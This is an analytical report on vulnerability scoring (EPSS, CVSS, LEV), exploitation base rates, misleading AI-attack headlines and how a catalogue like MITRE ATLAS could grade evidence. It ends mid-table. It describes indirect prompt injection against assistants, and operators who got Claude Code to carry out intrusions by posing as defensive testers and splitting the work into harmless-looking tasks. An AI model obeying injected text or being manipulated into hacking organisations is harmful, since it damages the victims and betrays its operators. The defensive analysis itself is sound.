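To repair 100 flaws that attackers were about to exploit, defenders would have to repair about 1,700 flaws under the CVSS rule and about 210 under the EPSS rule. EPSS requires far fewer repairs, even though more than half of the flaws it flagged had no recorded attack that month. But attacks that the sensors can't detect don't count against either rule, and the company ran the test itself.

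EPSS version 5 was released on June 15, 2026, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, and scores more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. The company measures how well the model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, on a scale where guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. On the same data, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514.

A new version of EPSS can change a company's workload even if the flaws stay the same. Version 4 added thousands of vulnerabilities used in malware and ransomware to the exploitation data. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a post on effort and coverage, shows that this probably changed how much work each threshold creates, with the results for versions 3 and 4 crossing at a score of about 2.5%. A company that repaired everything above a fixed score might therefore have suddenly had more or fewer flaws to repair.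 The developers hadn't chosen this shift, which happened because an EPSS score is the probability that a particular group of sensors will record an attack, and that group had changed.

### Combining old scores

EPSS predicts future attacks, but defenders also want to know whether attackers have already exploited a flaw that isn't in KEV. Mell and Spring proposed estimating this from the flaw's past EPSS scores. They call the result its Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) probability. If *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ are the flaw's scores at the start of each 30-day period since its first score, then

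LEV = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₙ).

Each bracket is the probability of no exploitation in one period. Multiplying the brackets gives the probability of no exploitation in any period, and subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one exploitation. For a flaw that scores 0.05 in twelve periods in a row, LEV is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 0.46. In one of Mell and Spring's examples, a flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 0.16, but its LEV after 19 months was 0.70.

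The multiplication treats the periods as independent, as if a year without attacks didn't make an attack the next month less likely. This can be badly wrong. Suppose attackers exploit the same 5 of 100 similar flaws every month and never exploit the other 95. EPSS's inputs don't include a record of past attacks, so it could accurately give all 100 flaws a score of 0.05 every month. After a year, each flaw would have an LEV of 0.46, although attackers had exploited only 5% of them.

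Mell and Spring describe LEV as a lower bound because attackers who have exploited a flaw once are likely to do so again. But in this example, that repeated exploitation makes LEV about nine times too high. They do list a mistaken assumption of independence as a possible source of error, and they write that LEV's margin of error is unknown because the data needed to test it isn't public.

LEV is still useful for finding gaps in a list of known attacks. Several hundred flaws had an LEV of almost 1, and many were missing from the KEV lists that Mell and Spring tested. A curator could look for evidence of attacks on those flaws first. But LEV can't replace such a list. Even a list of every flaw with an LEV above 0.1 would have included no more than 60% of CISA's KEV entries.

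### Why scoring systems disagree

A defender can also choose among several scoring systems, which often give different advice. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four of them on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The four were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, an academic model that predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and the affected product's history. (Microsoft has a separate index with the same name.)

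The systems agreed little more often than they would by chance. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of different systems, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. Ties made the rankings even less useful. CVSS gave so many flaws the same score that its "top 20" contained 198.

The kappa results overstate how much the scoring systems conflict. Koscinski and colleagues divided each system's scores into equal bands and checked whether two systems put a flaw in the same band. A CVSS score of 8 and an EPSS score of 0.05 count as a disagreement, but they can both be right, because a flaw can allow serious damage and still be unlikely to be exploited this month. Comparing how the systems rank the flaws is fairer, and by that measure CVSS correlated weakly to moderately with both EPSS and the Exploitability Index. Disagreement between people over a CVSS score is different,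 because they are trying to answer the same question.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, September 2026) found a clearer pattern. The study reconstructed the network behind the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid and compared scores for flaws in the network's software from CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a private threat score from the defence company Lockheed Martin, where three of the researchers work.

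EPSS and IronMiner, which are both meant to measure exploitation, ranked the flaws similarly, with a correlation of 0.77. Both correlated only moderately with CVSS. SSVC correlated weakly with the others, but it put 621 of 659 records in the same category, "Track", so there were few differences in rank to compare. These results support the view that much of the disagreement comes from the systems assessing different things. They don't show which system is best, because the researchers didn't compare the scores with later attacks.

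Hellsten and colleagues also stretched each EPSS score from 30 days to a year by assuming it would stay constant. The median score rose from 0.03 to 0.35. This calculation has the same independence problem as LEV, but it shows that a probability means little without a time period. A power company might ignore a 3% risk and act on a 35% risk, though both figures describe the same flaw.

### Did EPSS miss most of the exploited flaws?

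Koscinski and colleagues also checked EPSS against KEV. For each of the 1,226 vulnerabilities then in the catalogue, they looked up the EPSS score at the start of every month before CISA listed it. Only 244, or 19.9%, had ever scored 0.5 or more, and another 275 had no score before the listing. Excluding those 275 raises the share to about 26%. Monthly checks could have missed some short peaks, but most of the vulnerabilities still never reached 0.5.

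Parla found something similar for the most severe flaws. Of 57 recent KEV entries with CVSS scores of at least 9, 42 had consistently low EPSS scores before CISA listed them. Six others had EPSS scores of around 36% that jumped the day after the listing, which suggests that EPSS was partly reacting to KEV listings rather than predicting them.

A good reply to this criticism is that KEV lists flaws that have a remedy and reliable evidence of an attack, while EPSS predicts whether sensors will record an attempt in the next 30 days. CISA might add a flaw to KEV because a spy agency used it against three ministries, even if no EPSS sensor ever detected an attack.

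A good model will also give low scores to many exploited flaws when exploitation is rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 flaws a score of 1% and another 200 a score of 60%. If the scores are exactly right, attackers exploit 100 flaws in the first group and 120 in the second, so about 45% of the exploited flaws had a score of only 1%. To test the model, researchers would have to check how often attackers exploited *all* the flaws that scored 1%, including the 9,900 that nobody attacked. A study that starts from KEV can't do that because KEV lists only exploited flaws.

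The exploited flaws' high CVSS scores are weak evidence that CVSS predicts exploitation, because a rule that flags most flaws will catch most of the exploited ones. Thirteen of the 600 Microsoft flaws were in KEV, and CVSS rated 12 of them 7 or higher. But it rated more than half of all 600 that high, so its efficiency, the share of flagged flaws that were in KEV, was at most 4%.

The reply holds for EPSS as a statistical model, but a defender breached through a flaw that scored 1% still had no useful warning. In some cases, no score could have come in time. VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities is broader than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 23.4% of the flaws VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE records appeared.

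OpenEMR is free software that medical practices use for patient records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five flaws in it within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE identifiers on November 8. VulnCheck saw the attacks because it had put real, vulnerable copies of the software online as decoys. Almost four weeks later, none of the flaws was in CISA's KEV catalogue, so a study that used KEV to test predictions would have wrongly treated all five as unexploited.

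### How rare events limit prediction

Garrity puts the exploited share at 1.4% for the first half of 2026. This is the 495 flaws VulnCheck added to its list divided by the number of CVE records published in the same six months. The share had been 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that it was still about 1.4% in mid-November, when the year's CVE total passed 100,000.

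The figure doesn't measure the share of this year's flaws that attackers will eventually exploit, because many of the 495 flaws were older and attackers may yet exploit the new ones. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, deliberately does not divide the two counts. It notes that the number of CVE records has grown partly because more organisations can now issue identifiers, which is unrelated to what attackers do.

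Other definitions give very different base rates. The data for EPSS version 4 included evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month, or 5% of the roughly 239,000 in its comparison with CVSS, because attackers keep trying old flaws. Mell and Spring's method implied that attackers had exploited 14.6% of all published CVEs, though they have less confidence in their figures for older flaws.

At any of these rates, even a good predictor produces many false alarms. Suppose attackers exploit 1,400 of 100,000 flaws (1.4%), and a model flags 90% of the exploited flaws and 5% of the rest. It flags 1,260 exploited flaws and 4,930 unexploited ones, so its efficiency is about 20%. If attackers exploited 10% of flaws, the same model's efficiency would be 67%. To reach 50% at the 1.4% rate, it would have to flag no more than about 1.3% of unexploited flaws, instead of 5%.

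Overall accuracy does not show this problem. A model that predicted "not exploited" for every flaw would be right 98.6% of the time but would miss every flaw that was exploited.

AI may be lowering the base rate further. Researchers now use it to find flaws much faster, but the number that attackers exploit soon after publication has barely changed. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added about 200 flaws to its list within 31 days of their publication, close to its comparison figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Garrity notes that these figures are early, because evidence of exploitation often appears months or years later. If the base rate halved to 0.7%, the model in the example would have an efficiency of 11%, even though it was no worse at telling exploited flaws from the rest.

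### Do proofs of concept still predict attacks?

Public exploit code used to take a fair amount of skill and time to produce, because somebody had to understand the flaw and write an attack before other people could copy it. EPSS has at times relied heavily on such code as a signal. Parla describes how, under version 2 of EPSS, the score for a flaw in the logging tool Log4j fell by more than 30 percentage points when its Metasploit module disappeared from public view, and recovered when the module returned about 25 days later. The flaw itself had not changed, and plenty of other exploit code was available in the meantime.

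Code that looks like an exploit is now very easy to produce. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers, and linked much of the year's growth to AI-written code, some of which was misleading or didn't work. CyberScoop reported that attackers had exploited only 422 of the year's vulnerabilities by the end of the year. Even if exploit code existed for all 422, they would make up only about 4% of the vulnerabilities with such code.

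The problem continued in 2026. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 proofs of concept and write-ups by mid-August. Fake AI-written exploits had become common for well-known flaws, but the researchers' most common reason for rejecting a code repository was that it contained no exploit code, only a polished description or a placeholder.

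Companies' counts vary widely with the definition they use. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* found a public proof of concept for only 2.6% of the CVEs issued between January 2024 and September 2025. VulnCheck's 10,480 flaws would be more than a fifth of the 48,150 CVE records that Cornelißen gives for 2025. The difference in periods is too small to explain the gap.

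Public exploit code becomes a weaker predictor of exploitation if AI makes such code much more common for flaws that nobody exploits. As a hypothetical example, suppose people publish code for 40% of exploited flaws and 5% of the others. With a base rate of 1.4%, a flaw with public code has about a 10% chance of exploitation. If AI raises these shares to 50% and 30%, that chance falls to about 2.3%, even though exploited flaws are more likely than before to have code.

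None of these reports directly measures how well proofs of concept predicted attacks before and after AI made them easy to produce. But the evidence strongly suggests that the mere existence of a repository is now a weaker sign that an attack will follow. Code that somebody has run successfully against the real product is probably still a good warning, because an attacker can use it too. Version 5 of EPSS recognises and sorts exploit code better, which may explain part of its improvement, but Empirical Security didn't publish the effect of that change alone.

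The lack of public exploit code is also poor evidence that attackers won't exploit a flaw. About a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck linked to ransomware still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the criminals had evidently written or bought private ones.

In ATLAS, a technique can qualify as Demonstrated through a successful proof of concept. As AI makes such tests easier to run, more techniques will probably qualify even if attackers are no more interested in them. Defenders should therefore be careful about treating the grade as a sign that criminals will soon use a technique.

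### Can the method work for AI techniques?

EPSS can already help with some attacks on AI, because many AI products are ordinary software with CVE identifiers. Garrity counted 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of 2026. Attackers used two flaws in LangFlow, a tool for building AI agents, to get in, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. A company that runs LangFlow can look up the EPSS scores for those flaws. But indirect prompt injection has no EPSS score, and for several reasons nobody could currently calculate a good one.

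One obstacle to prediction is the small number of cases. ATLAS had 178 entries in July 2026, while version 3 of EPSS had more than eight times that many inputs. A model with so many inputs could memorise every ATLAS grade and still fail to predict new ones. The 68 Realized entries aren't 68 separate events, because the catalogue had only 18 incidents and a single incident can raise several grades. The grades also have no dates, so a researcher couldn't easily work out what was known before each technique became Realized.

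Techniques are also too broad for the kind of forecast EPSS makes. Suppose 100,000 companies use email assistants, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an indirect injection attack in a given month. If the attacks are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A forecast that somebody will use the technique next month is almost certain to be right, but it's nearly useless to a hospital whose own risk is 0.01%. Even individual vulnerabilities may be too broad. Empirical Security argues in a 2026 series, *Naming without Knowing*, that the data in vulnerability records are too coarse to reflect patterns of exploitation, and a technique covers a much wider range of cases than a vulnerability does.

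Estimating the hospital's risk would require knowing how many assistants were exposed to attack and how many of them were targeted. Most reports of attacks on AI give neither number. The web crawl by Khodayari and colleagues is a partial exception. It compared the hosts that carried planted instructions with all the hosts in a web archive, but it didn't count how many assistants read the pages containing those instructions. Without such totals, forecasts can be hard to check afterwards. Gartner's 2020 forecast, for example, gave attacks on AI as a share of all cyberattacks, so checking it would require a count of both.

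The hardest data to get is reliable evidence that an attack did not happen. EPSS's developers have a network of sensors that can recognise attempts against thousands of known flaws, so a month without a detection is some evidence that nobody attacked a given flaw. For most AI techniques, the only such evidence is the lack of a published report. A model trained on ATLAS grades would therefore predict which techniques get into case studies. It would probably underestimate attacks that are hard to detect, such as the recovery of training data.

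AI providers could supply some of the missing numbers. If a provider checked a random sample of 10,000 assistants for a month and found no successful injections, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000, provided its checks would have caught any that occurred. That would give the hospital an estimate of its present risk, though it wouldn't predict which technique criminals will use next. Repeating the check every month would show whether the risk was rising.

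Until such data exist, a catalogue's maintainers can still ask experts for forecasts, as long as the questions are narrow enough to settle. For example, they could ask whether the maker of a named email assistant will confirm by the end of 2027 that an injected message was used to steal a customer's data, although a theft that nobody notices would count as a no. Asking whether prompt injection will "become a serious threat" is too vague. Once a few dozen narrow questions have been settled, the maintainers could check whether events to which the experts gave a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time.

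## What misleads defenders and policymakers?

Most people who set security budgets or write laws learn about attacks from headlines, company reports and secondhand statistics rather than from the ATLAS file. A doubtful claim can sound more certain each time someone repeats it, as happened with three widely reported claims in 2025. All three concern attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI, but readers can misjudge a report of prompt injection in the same ways.

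### A prototype mistaken for a crime

On August 27, 2025, the security company ESET said it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware normally carries its own code for encrypting a victim's files, which criminals then demand money to unlock. PromptLock instead carried prompts for a free OpenAI language model, which wrote small programs to search a computer's files, copy some of them and encrypt them. Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* ran under the line "Hackers finally discover a practical use for local AI models".

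The program's real makers were researchers at New York University. ESET learned this two days after its announcement, according to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, published by NYU's Tandon School of Engineering. During testing, the researchers had uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a file for antivirus programs to scan. ESET found it there and didn't know it came from academic research, Infosecurity Magazine's *First AI-Powered Ransomware* reports.

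*Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the researchers' own paper, presents the program as a feasibility test under controlled conditions. The program could not spread across a network or persist on a computer, and it had no advanced methods of avoiding detection. This would support a grade of Feasible on the ATLAS scale.

ESET was more careful than the headlines. It wrote in *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. But in a press release, ESET (2025) also called the threat "very real". After learning where the program came from, the company maintained that it was the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That claim is true if "ransomware" means a kind of program, but many readers probably take it to mean a kind of crime, and in that sense the claim is false.

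More than two months after the correction, Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* still listed PromptLock as an example of AI-powered ransomware, even though the article warned against hype. It described the AI-written programs as reportedly running on "infected systems" and didn't mention the university. A curator could avoid this mistake by asking who the victim was.

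### How eight gangs became 80% of attacks

The working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI. Its writers included two people from the MIT Sloan School of Management and two from the company Safe Security.

Siegel and colleagues reached the total of 2,272 attacks by labelling eight gangs as users of AI and counting every recorded attack by each, from LockBit's 815 to FunkSec's 74. By this method, all 815 of LockBit's attacks would count even if it had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note.

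Some of the labels also had little support. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a forecast for the year after the period in question. The evidence for FunkSec was better. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the gang probably used AI to help develop its ransomware. If only FunkSec's attacks counted, the share would be 2.6%.

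The claim became stronger as people repeated it. In the body of the paper, the attacks were "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", but in the executive summary, AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". By September, Sivesind (2025) was telling security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

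A security manager who believed this might spend money on detecting AI-written malware instead of on updates and password security. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, wrote that companies that respond to break-ins mostly trace them to stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Beaumont called the paper's findings "almost complete nonsense" and that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper. Michael Siegel replied that the main points were that ransomware gangs are using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare now. These points are reasonable, but none depends on the 80% figure, and the second implies that nobody yet had a good measurement.

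MIT Sloan also gave its blog post about the paper a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Pixel Envy noted, however, that TechRadar had not corrected its earlier report that "only 20% of ransomware is not powered by A.I." or mentioned that report when covering the withdrawal.

### An account that outsiders can't check

In November 2025 Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. According to the report, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write an attack and use it, and a person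 spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and giving approval.

The operators got Claude's help by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests and splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless. That part of the campaign was an attack on an AI system, so the case matters for ATLAS too.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of evidence. Reports of this kind usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none, so defenders couldn't find out whether they had been victims too, as the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out.

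A month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published a better-documented report on another group, believed to be linked to China, that probably used language models. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Volexity published indicators and explained its reasoning, which relied partly on the group's "nonsensical decisions".

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. One researcher quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* called the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. Anthropic benefits from attention to its models' abilities, but Meta also had an interest in the dispute because it published open models. Neither company's interest is good evidence about whether the attack took place.

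Some parts of Anthropic's account deserve more confidence than others. Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do, so its claim that somebody used Claude for these attacks is fairly strong. It also wrote that it had notified affected organisations and the authorities, who could have contradicted an invented story. Its claim that the group worked for the Chinese state may be right, but Anthropic published almost nothing that would let an outsider judge.

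The 80 to 90% figure for Claude's share of the work is the weakest part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests but didn't define a unit of work. Two minutes spent approving a break-in may matter more than an hour of scanning. Anthropic saw only the group's use of Claude, so if the spies did other work by hand or with another company's model, Claude's share was lower. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that experts had particular doubts about this part of the account.

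Early readers also saw a serious error in a shorter summary on Anthropic's website. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second".

Two weeks after the report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) sent Anthropic a letter that asked it to testify and clearly attributed the account to the company. Later accounts were less precise. After the December hearing, Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* described the campaign as "something that actually happened" to about 30 "US targets", although Anthropic had reported roughly 30 global targets. A legislator who read only Lee's opening could easily believe that investigators had confirmed an attack on 30 American organisations.

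Anthropic has since published more evidence that outsiders can check. Its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, has sections for indicators of compromise and connects one group's methods to a separate report by Microsoft. This doesn't confirm the 2025 account, but it shows that an AI provider can release such evidence.

### More entries don't mean more attacks

The number of entries in ATLAS grew by 59% between September 2025 and July 2026. That number can rise because MITRE describes an old method for the first time or divides one technique into several, so a briefing for a minister would be misleading if it said that threats to AI rose by 59%. The number of case studies roughly doubled over the same period, but most of them are exercises.

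Lists of incidents can mislead in the same way. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025). The entry makes clear that nobody had used the program maliciously, but someone who only counts entries would miss this.

Company reports are also poor evidence of trends. Anthropic warns that its September 2026 report covers the most notable and novel cases it found, which "aren't typical misuse."

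### Eight "real-world" attacks and one clear fraud

A case described as real may not involve an attacker. Edward Raff, Michel Benaroch and Andrew Farris examined this problem in 2023 in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They took most of their cases from ATLAS and added well-known research presented as practical or real-world. They left out cases with no other detailed source and those that relied only on human effort, such as the abuse of Tay.

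They considered an attack real-world if it took place outside academia, against an organisation that didn't want it, and with malicious intent. They then listed six reasons why a reported attack might pose less risk than it seems to:

- The attacker has an easier way to achieve the same goal.
- The attack wouldn't give a real attacker what they want.
- The defender can largely prevent it by ordinary means, without changing the model.
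- It happened only in an academic setting, with carefully prepared data.
- Academics attacked a realistic or live system without malice, and it is unclear who would do so in earnest.
- Outsiders reported a usable attack to the company, which took action, but there may be no confirmed criminal use.

Eight cases remained:

| Case | What happened | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers got malware past the product by adding text that it associated with trusted files | Reported to the company |
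| Translation service | Researchers trained a copy of the model on its answers | Academic setting; no malice; little to gain |
| Clearview AI | A configuration error exposed code and training data | Reported to the company |
| Sticker on a hat | Researchers printed a pattern that confuses face recognition | Academic setting; little to gain; easier alternatives |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy of the filter and used it to get messages past the original | Little to gain; reported to the company |
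| Chinese tax office | Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass identity checks, and took $77 million | Ordinary defences available |
| Google and Bing | Google accused Microsoft in 2011 of copying its search results, which Microsoft disputed | None |
| Voice identification | Researchers played a sound that made a system accept the wrong speaker | Academic setting; ordinary defences available; little to gain |

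Only the tax fraud clearly involved a malicious attacker. The objections to the other cases are often persuasive. A bright sticker on a hat, for example, would draw attention to someone trying to hide. Copying the translation service would have required repeating the attack more than 5,000 times to cover every pair of languages, and building a new service might have been no harder.

The list of objections mixes two judgments. The first three objections concern how much a defender should worry about an attack, and the last three concern whether a malicious attack took place. The only objection to the tax fraud is that fingerprints or in-person registration could have prevented much of it. That is useful advice, but the attack still happened and $77 million was lost.

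The review by Raff and colleagues is also out of date. Cases made public since 2023 include the theft of email through the Postmark copy and a hidden prompt meant to get a scam past AI advertising checks. The review's count of one clear crime in eight cases reflects the evidence available at the time and should not be quoted as the current share of malicious cases.

### "Realized" doesn't mean common

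MITRE needs only one incident to grade a technique as Realized, so the label covers both a method that criminals used once and one they use every day. Raff and colleagues provide a way to calculate how much this difference matters, by comparing an ordinary model with a hardened one, which is trained to resist altered inputs. Hardening usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost through hardening. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a mistake on an attack costs *c*ₐ. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the hardened model is wrong about attacks only as often as it is wrong about anything else. The expected cost per input is then:

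Ordinary model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*

Hardened model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, dividing by that cost leaves 1 − *A* + *Ap* for the ordinary model and 1 − *A* + *z* for the hardened one. Hardening therefore pays only if

*z* < *Ap*.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, hardening can lower its accuracy by up to 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points, before it causes more mistakes than it prevents. Out of 100,000 inputs, the ordinary model gets 4,950 of the 99,000 legitimate ones and all 1,000 attacks wrong, for 5,950 mistakes. A hardened model with 94.05% accuracy makes the same number. If hardening reduced accuracy to 93%, the model would make 7,000 mistakes, and the company's customers would be worse off than without it.

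The assumptions favour hardening, since real attacks often fail. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a third of attacks succeeded in the example, the limit would fall to about 0.28 percentage points. The rule also leaves out the computation needed for training, which hardening can multiply by 100 to more than 1,000.

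Unequal costs can reverse the result. A bank may recover money that it lends by mistake to an honest customer, but not money that a fraudster has moved abroad. The general condition is

*z* < *c*ₐ*pA* / (*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*).

If a mistake on an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the limit at *p* = 1% rises to about 48 percentage points, so almost any hardening would be worthwhile. If the harm ratio stays the same but only 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, the limit falls back to about 0.94 points.

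A Realized grade can't settle this choice because it shows only that someone has faced the attack. The grade is the same for a company where attacks make up 10% of inputs and for one that has never received any. To estimate its own *p*, a company can have people check a random sample of its model's decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If the checkers would recognise an attack and find none in 3,000 inputs, *p* is very probably below about 0.1%. With equal costs, hardening would then be worthwhile only if it reduced accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

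### "Theoretical" doesn't mean safe

A system can be vulnerable to an attack that has no confirmed victim, but so many exaggerated reports make it tempting to ignore such attacks. Infosecurity Magazine advises security teams to "focus their defensive efforts only on proven threats". This would save money on false alarms, but it could leave teams unprepared for attacks that work but have no recorded victims. EchoLeak has no known victims, yet until Microsoft fixed it, anyone who discovered the flaw could have tried to steal a company's files. The Cylance attack also worked on a product that people were relying on, whether or not any criminal had used it.

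Defenders who wait for an incident also lose time they may need. Attackers had exploited the software flaws in Bilge and Dumitraș's study for a median of eight months before the flaws were disclosed. Suppose attacks on email assistants stay hidden for as long, and a hospital needs nine months to replace its assistant with a safer one. If the hospital starts only when the first report appears, its patients' records will be exposed for 17 months after the first attack.

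Attackers' methods can spread quickly in that time. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that every class of attacker it investigated was using the methods it had described in a report ten months earlier. In one operation by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. This evidence comes mostly from one company, but a defender who dismissed the 2025 report because it had no indicators would have lost most of a year.

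The best argument for publishing prototypes is that they can give defenders time to prepare. NYU described its ransomware study as "an early warning to help defenders prepare countermeasures", according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. The program served that purpose even though the first headlines about it were wrong.

Raff and colleagues expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They advise companies to at least include model hardening in their long-term plans, and they want governments, banks and successful model suppliers to assess their risks and strengthen their most exposed models.

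Defenders should need more proof of an attack when the defence against it has greater drawbacks. For example, a hospital could require a person's approval before its AI assistant sends data to an unfamiliar address. This takes a few seconds each time and is easy to reverse, so a successful test by researchers is reason enough to do it. Hardening the hospital's X-ray diagnosis model against attacks could cause more wrong diagnoses every day, so the hospital should first have some evidence of how often anyone attacks such models.

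Legislators can make the same distinction. At the December 2025 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), subcommittee chairman Andrew Ogles wanted risks "addressed early rather than after serious harm has occurred". Shri Thanedar, the senior Democrat on the other subcommittee, asked Congress to extend a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. That proposal made sense whether or not Claude had done 80% of the spies' work, because companies that can share their records without risking liability are better able to check such claims.

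## How should a knowledge base grade the evidence?

A hospital can't use a one-word grade to decide both whether to restrict its AI assistant and whether to harden its X-ray model, because the two decisions need different amounts of proof. A catalogue could instead publish the facts about each attack in separate fields and use fixed rules to derive a short headline label from them.

The scheme proposed below takes many of its fields from published work. Bieringer and colleagues asked 12 experts what they would want in a report of an AI security incident, and the standards body ETSI chose the resulting taxonomy as the basis for a standard. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. Neither had a field for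 the AI application's version, the incident's severity or its cause. Their schema adds all three.

| Field | Taken from published work | Added by this proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting: the most realistic place where the attack has worked | Laboratory, realistic test and real incident, from ATLAS | A separate value for tests on live products |
| Actor: who attacked, and whether the system's owner had agreed | Permission, from CISA; intent, from Bieringer and colleagues | Values for researchers without permission, businesses, and AI agents whose targets nobody chose |
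| Outcome: attempt, success or harm | Attempts, from CISA; harm, from Bieringer and colleagues | One ordered scale |
| Source and corroboration | Separate ratings for the source and the claim, from the Admiralty code | Questions of fact in place of ratings |
| Dates: first and last sighting | A date, an interval or "unknown", from Bieringer and colleagues | The last sighting and the last review |
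| Variant and system | Versions, from Bieringer and colleagues and from Agarwal and Nene | The exact sub-technique, and whether the vendor has fixed the product |
| Frequency: attacks as a share of a known total | Separate estimates of harm and exposure, from Mengesha and colleagues | Counts of attacks as well as of harm |

Every field can also hold "unknown", "none found" or "not reviewed". "Unknown" means that the evidence leaves the question open. "None found" means that somebody searched and found nothing, and it is recorded with the date and place of the search. "Not reviewed" means that nobody has looked yet.

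Curators should fill in the fields for each case, not for the technique as a whole. Researchers made indirect prompt injection work on Bing Chat, a live product, and fraudsters have tried it on AI systems that check advertisements. If one record combined "live product", "fraudster" and "success", readers would conclude that a fraudster had successfully attacked a live product, which nobody has reported. The catalogue should therefore show the most realistic test and the best-supported real attack side by side.

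Frequency will usually be the hardest field to fill. Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with a question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, what event to count and over what period. For example, how many email assistants that read mail from strangers leak data through an injected message each month? They prefer direct measurement, then estimates that combine partial sources, then expert judgement. They give no estimate if the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

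The number of entries in a catalogue is a poor measure of how often a harm occurs. In a case study of chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, Mengesha and colleagues found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025. They estimated that those entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

### Rating the source and the claim

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War for reports that analysts couldn't fully check. It gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its claim:

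| Source | Claim |
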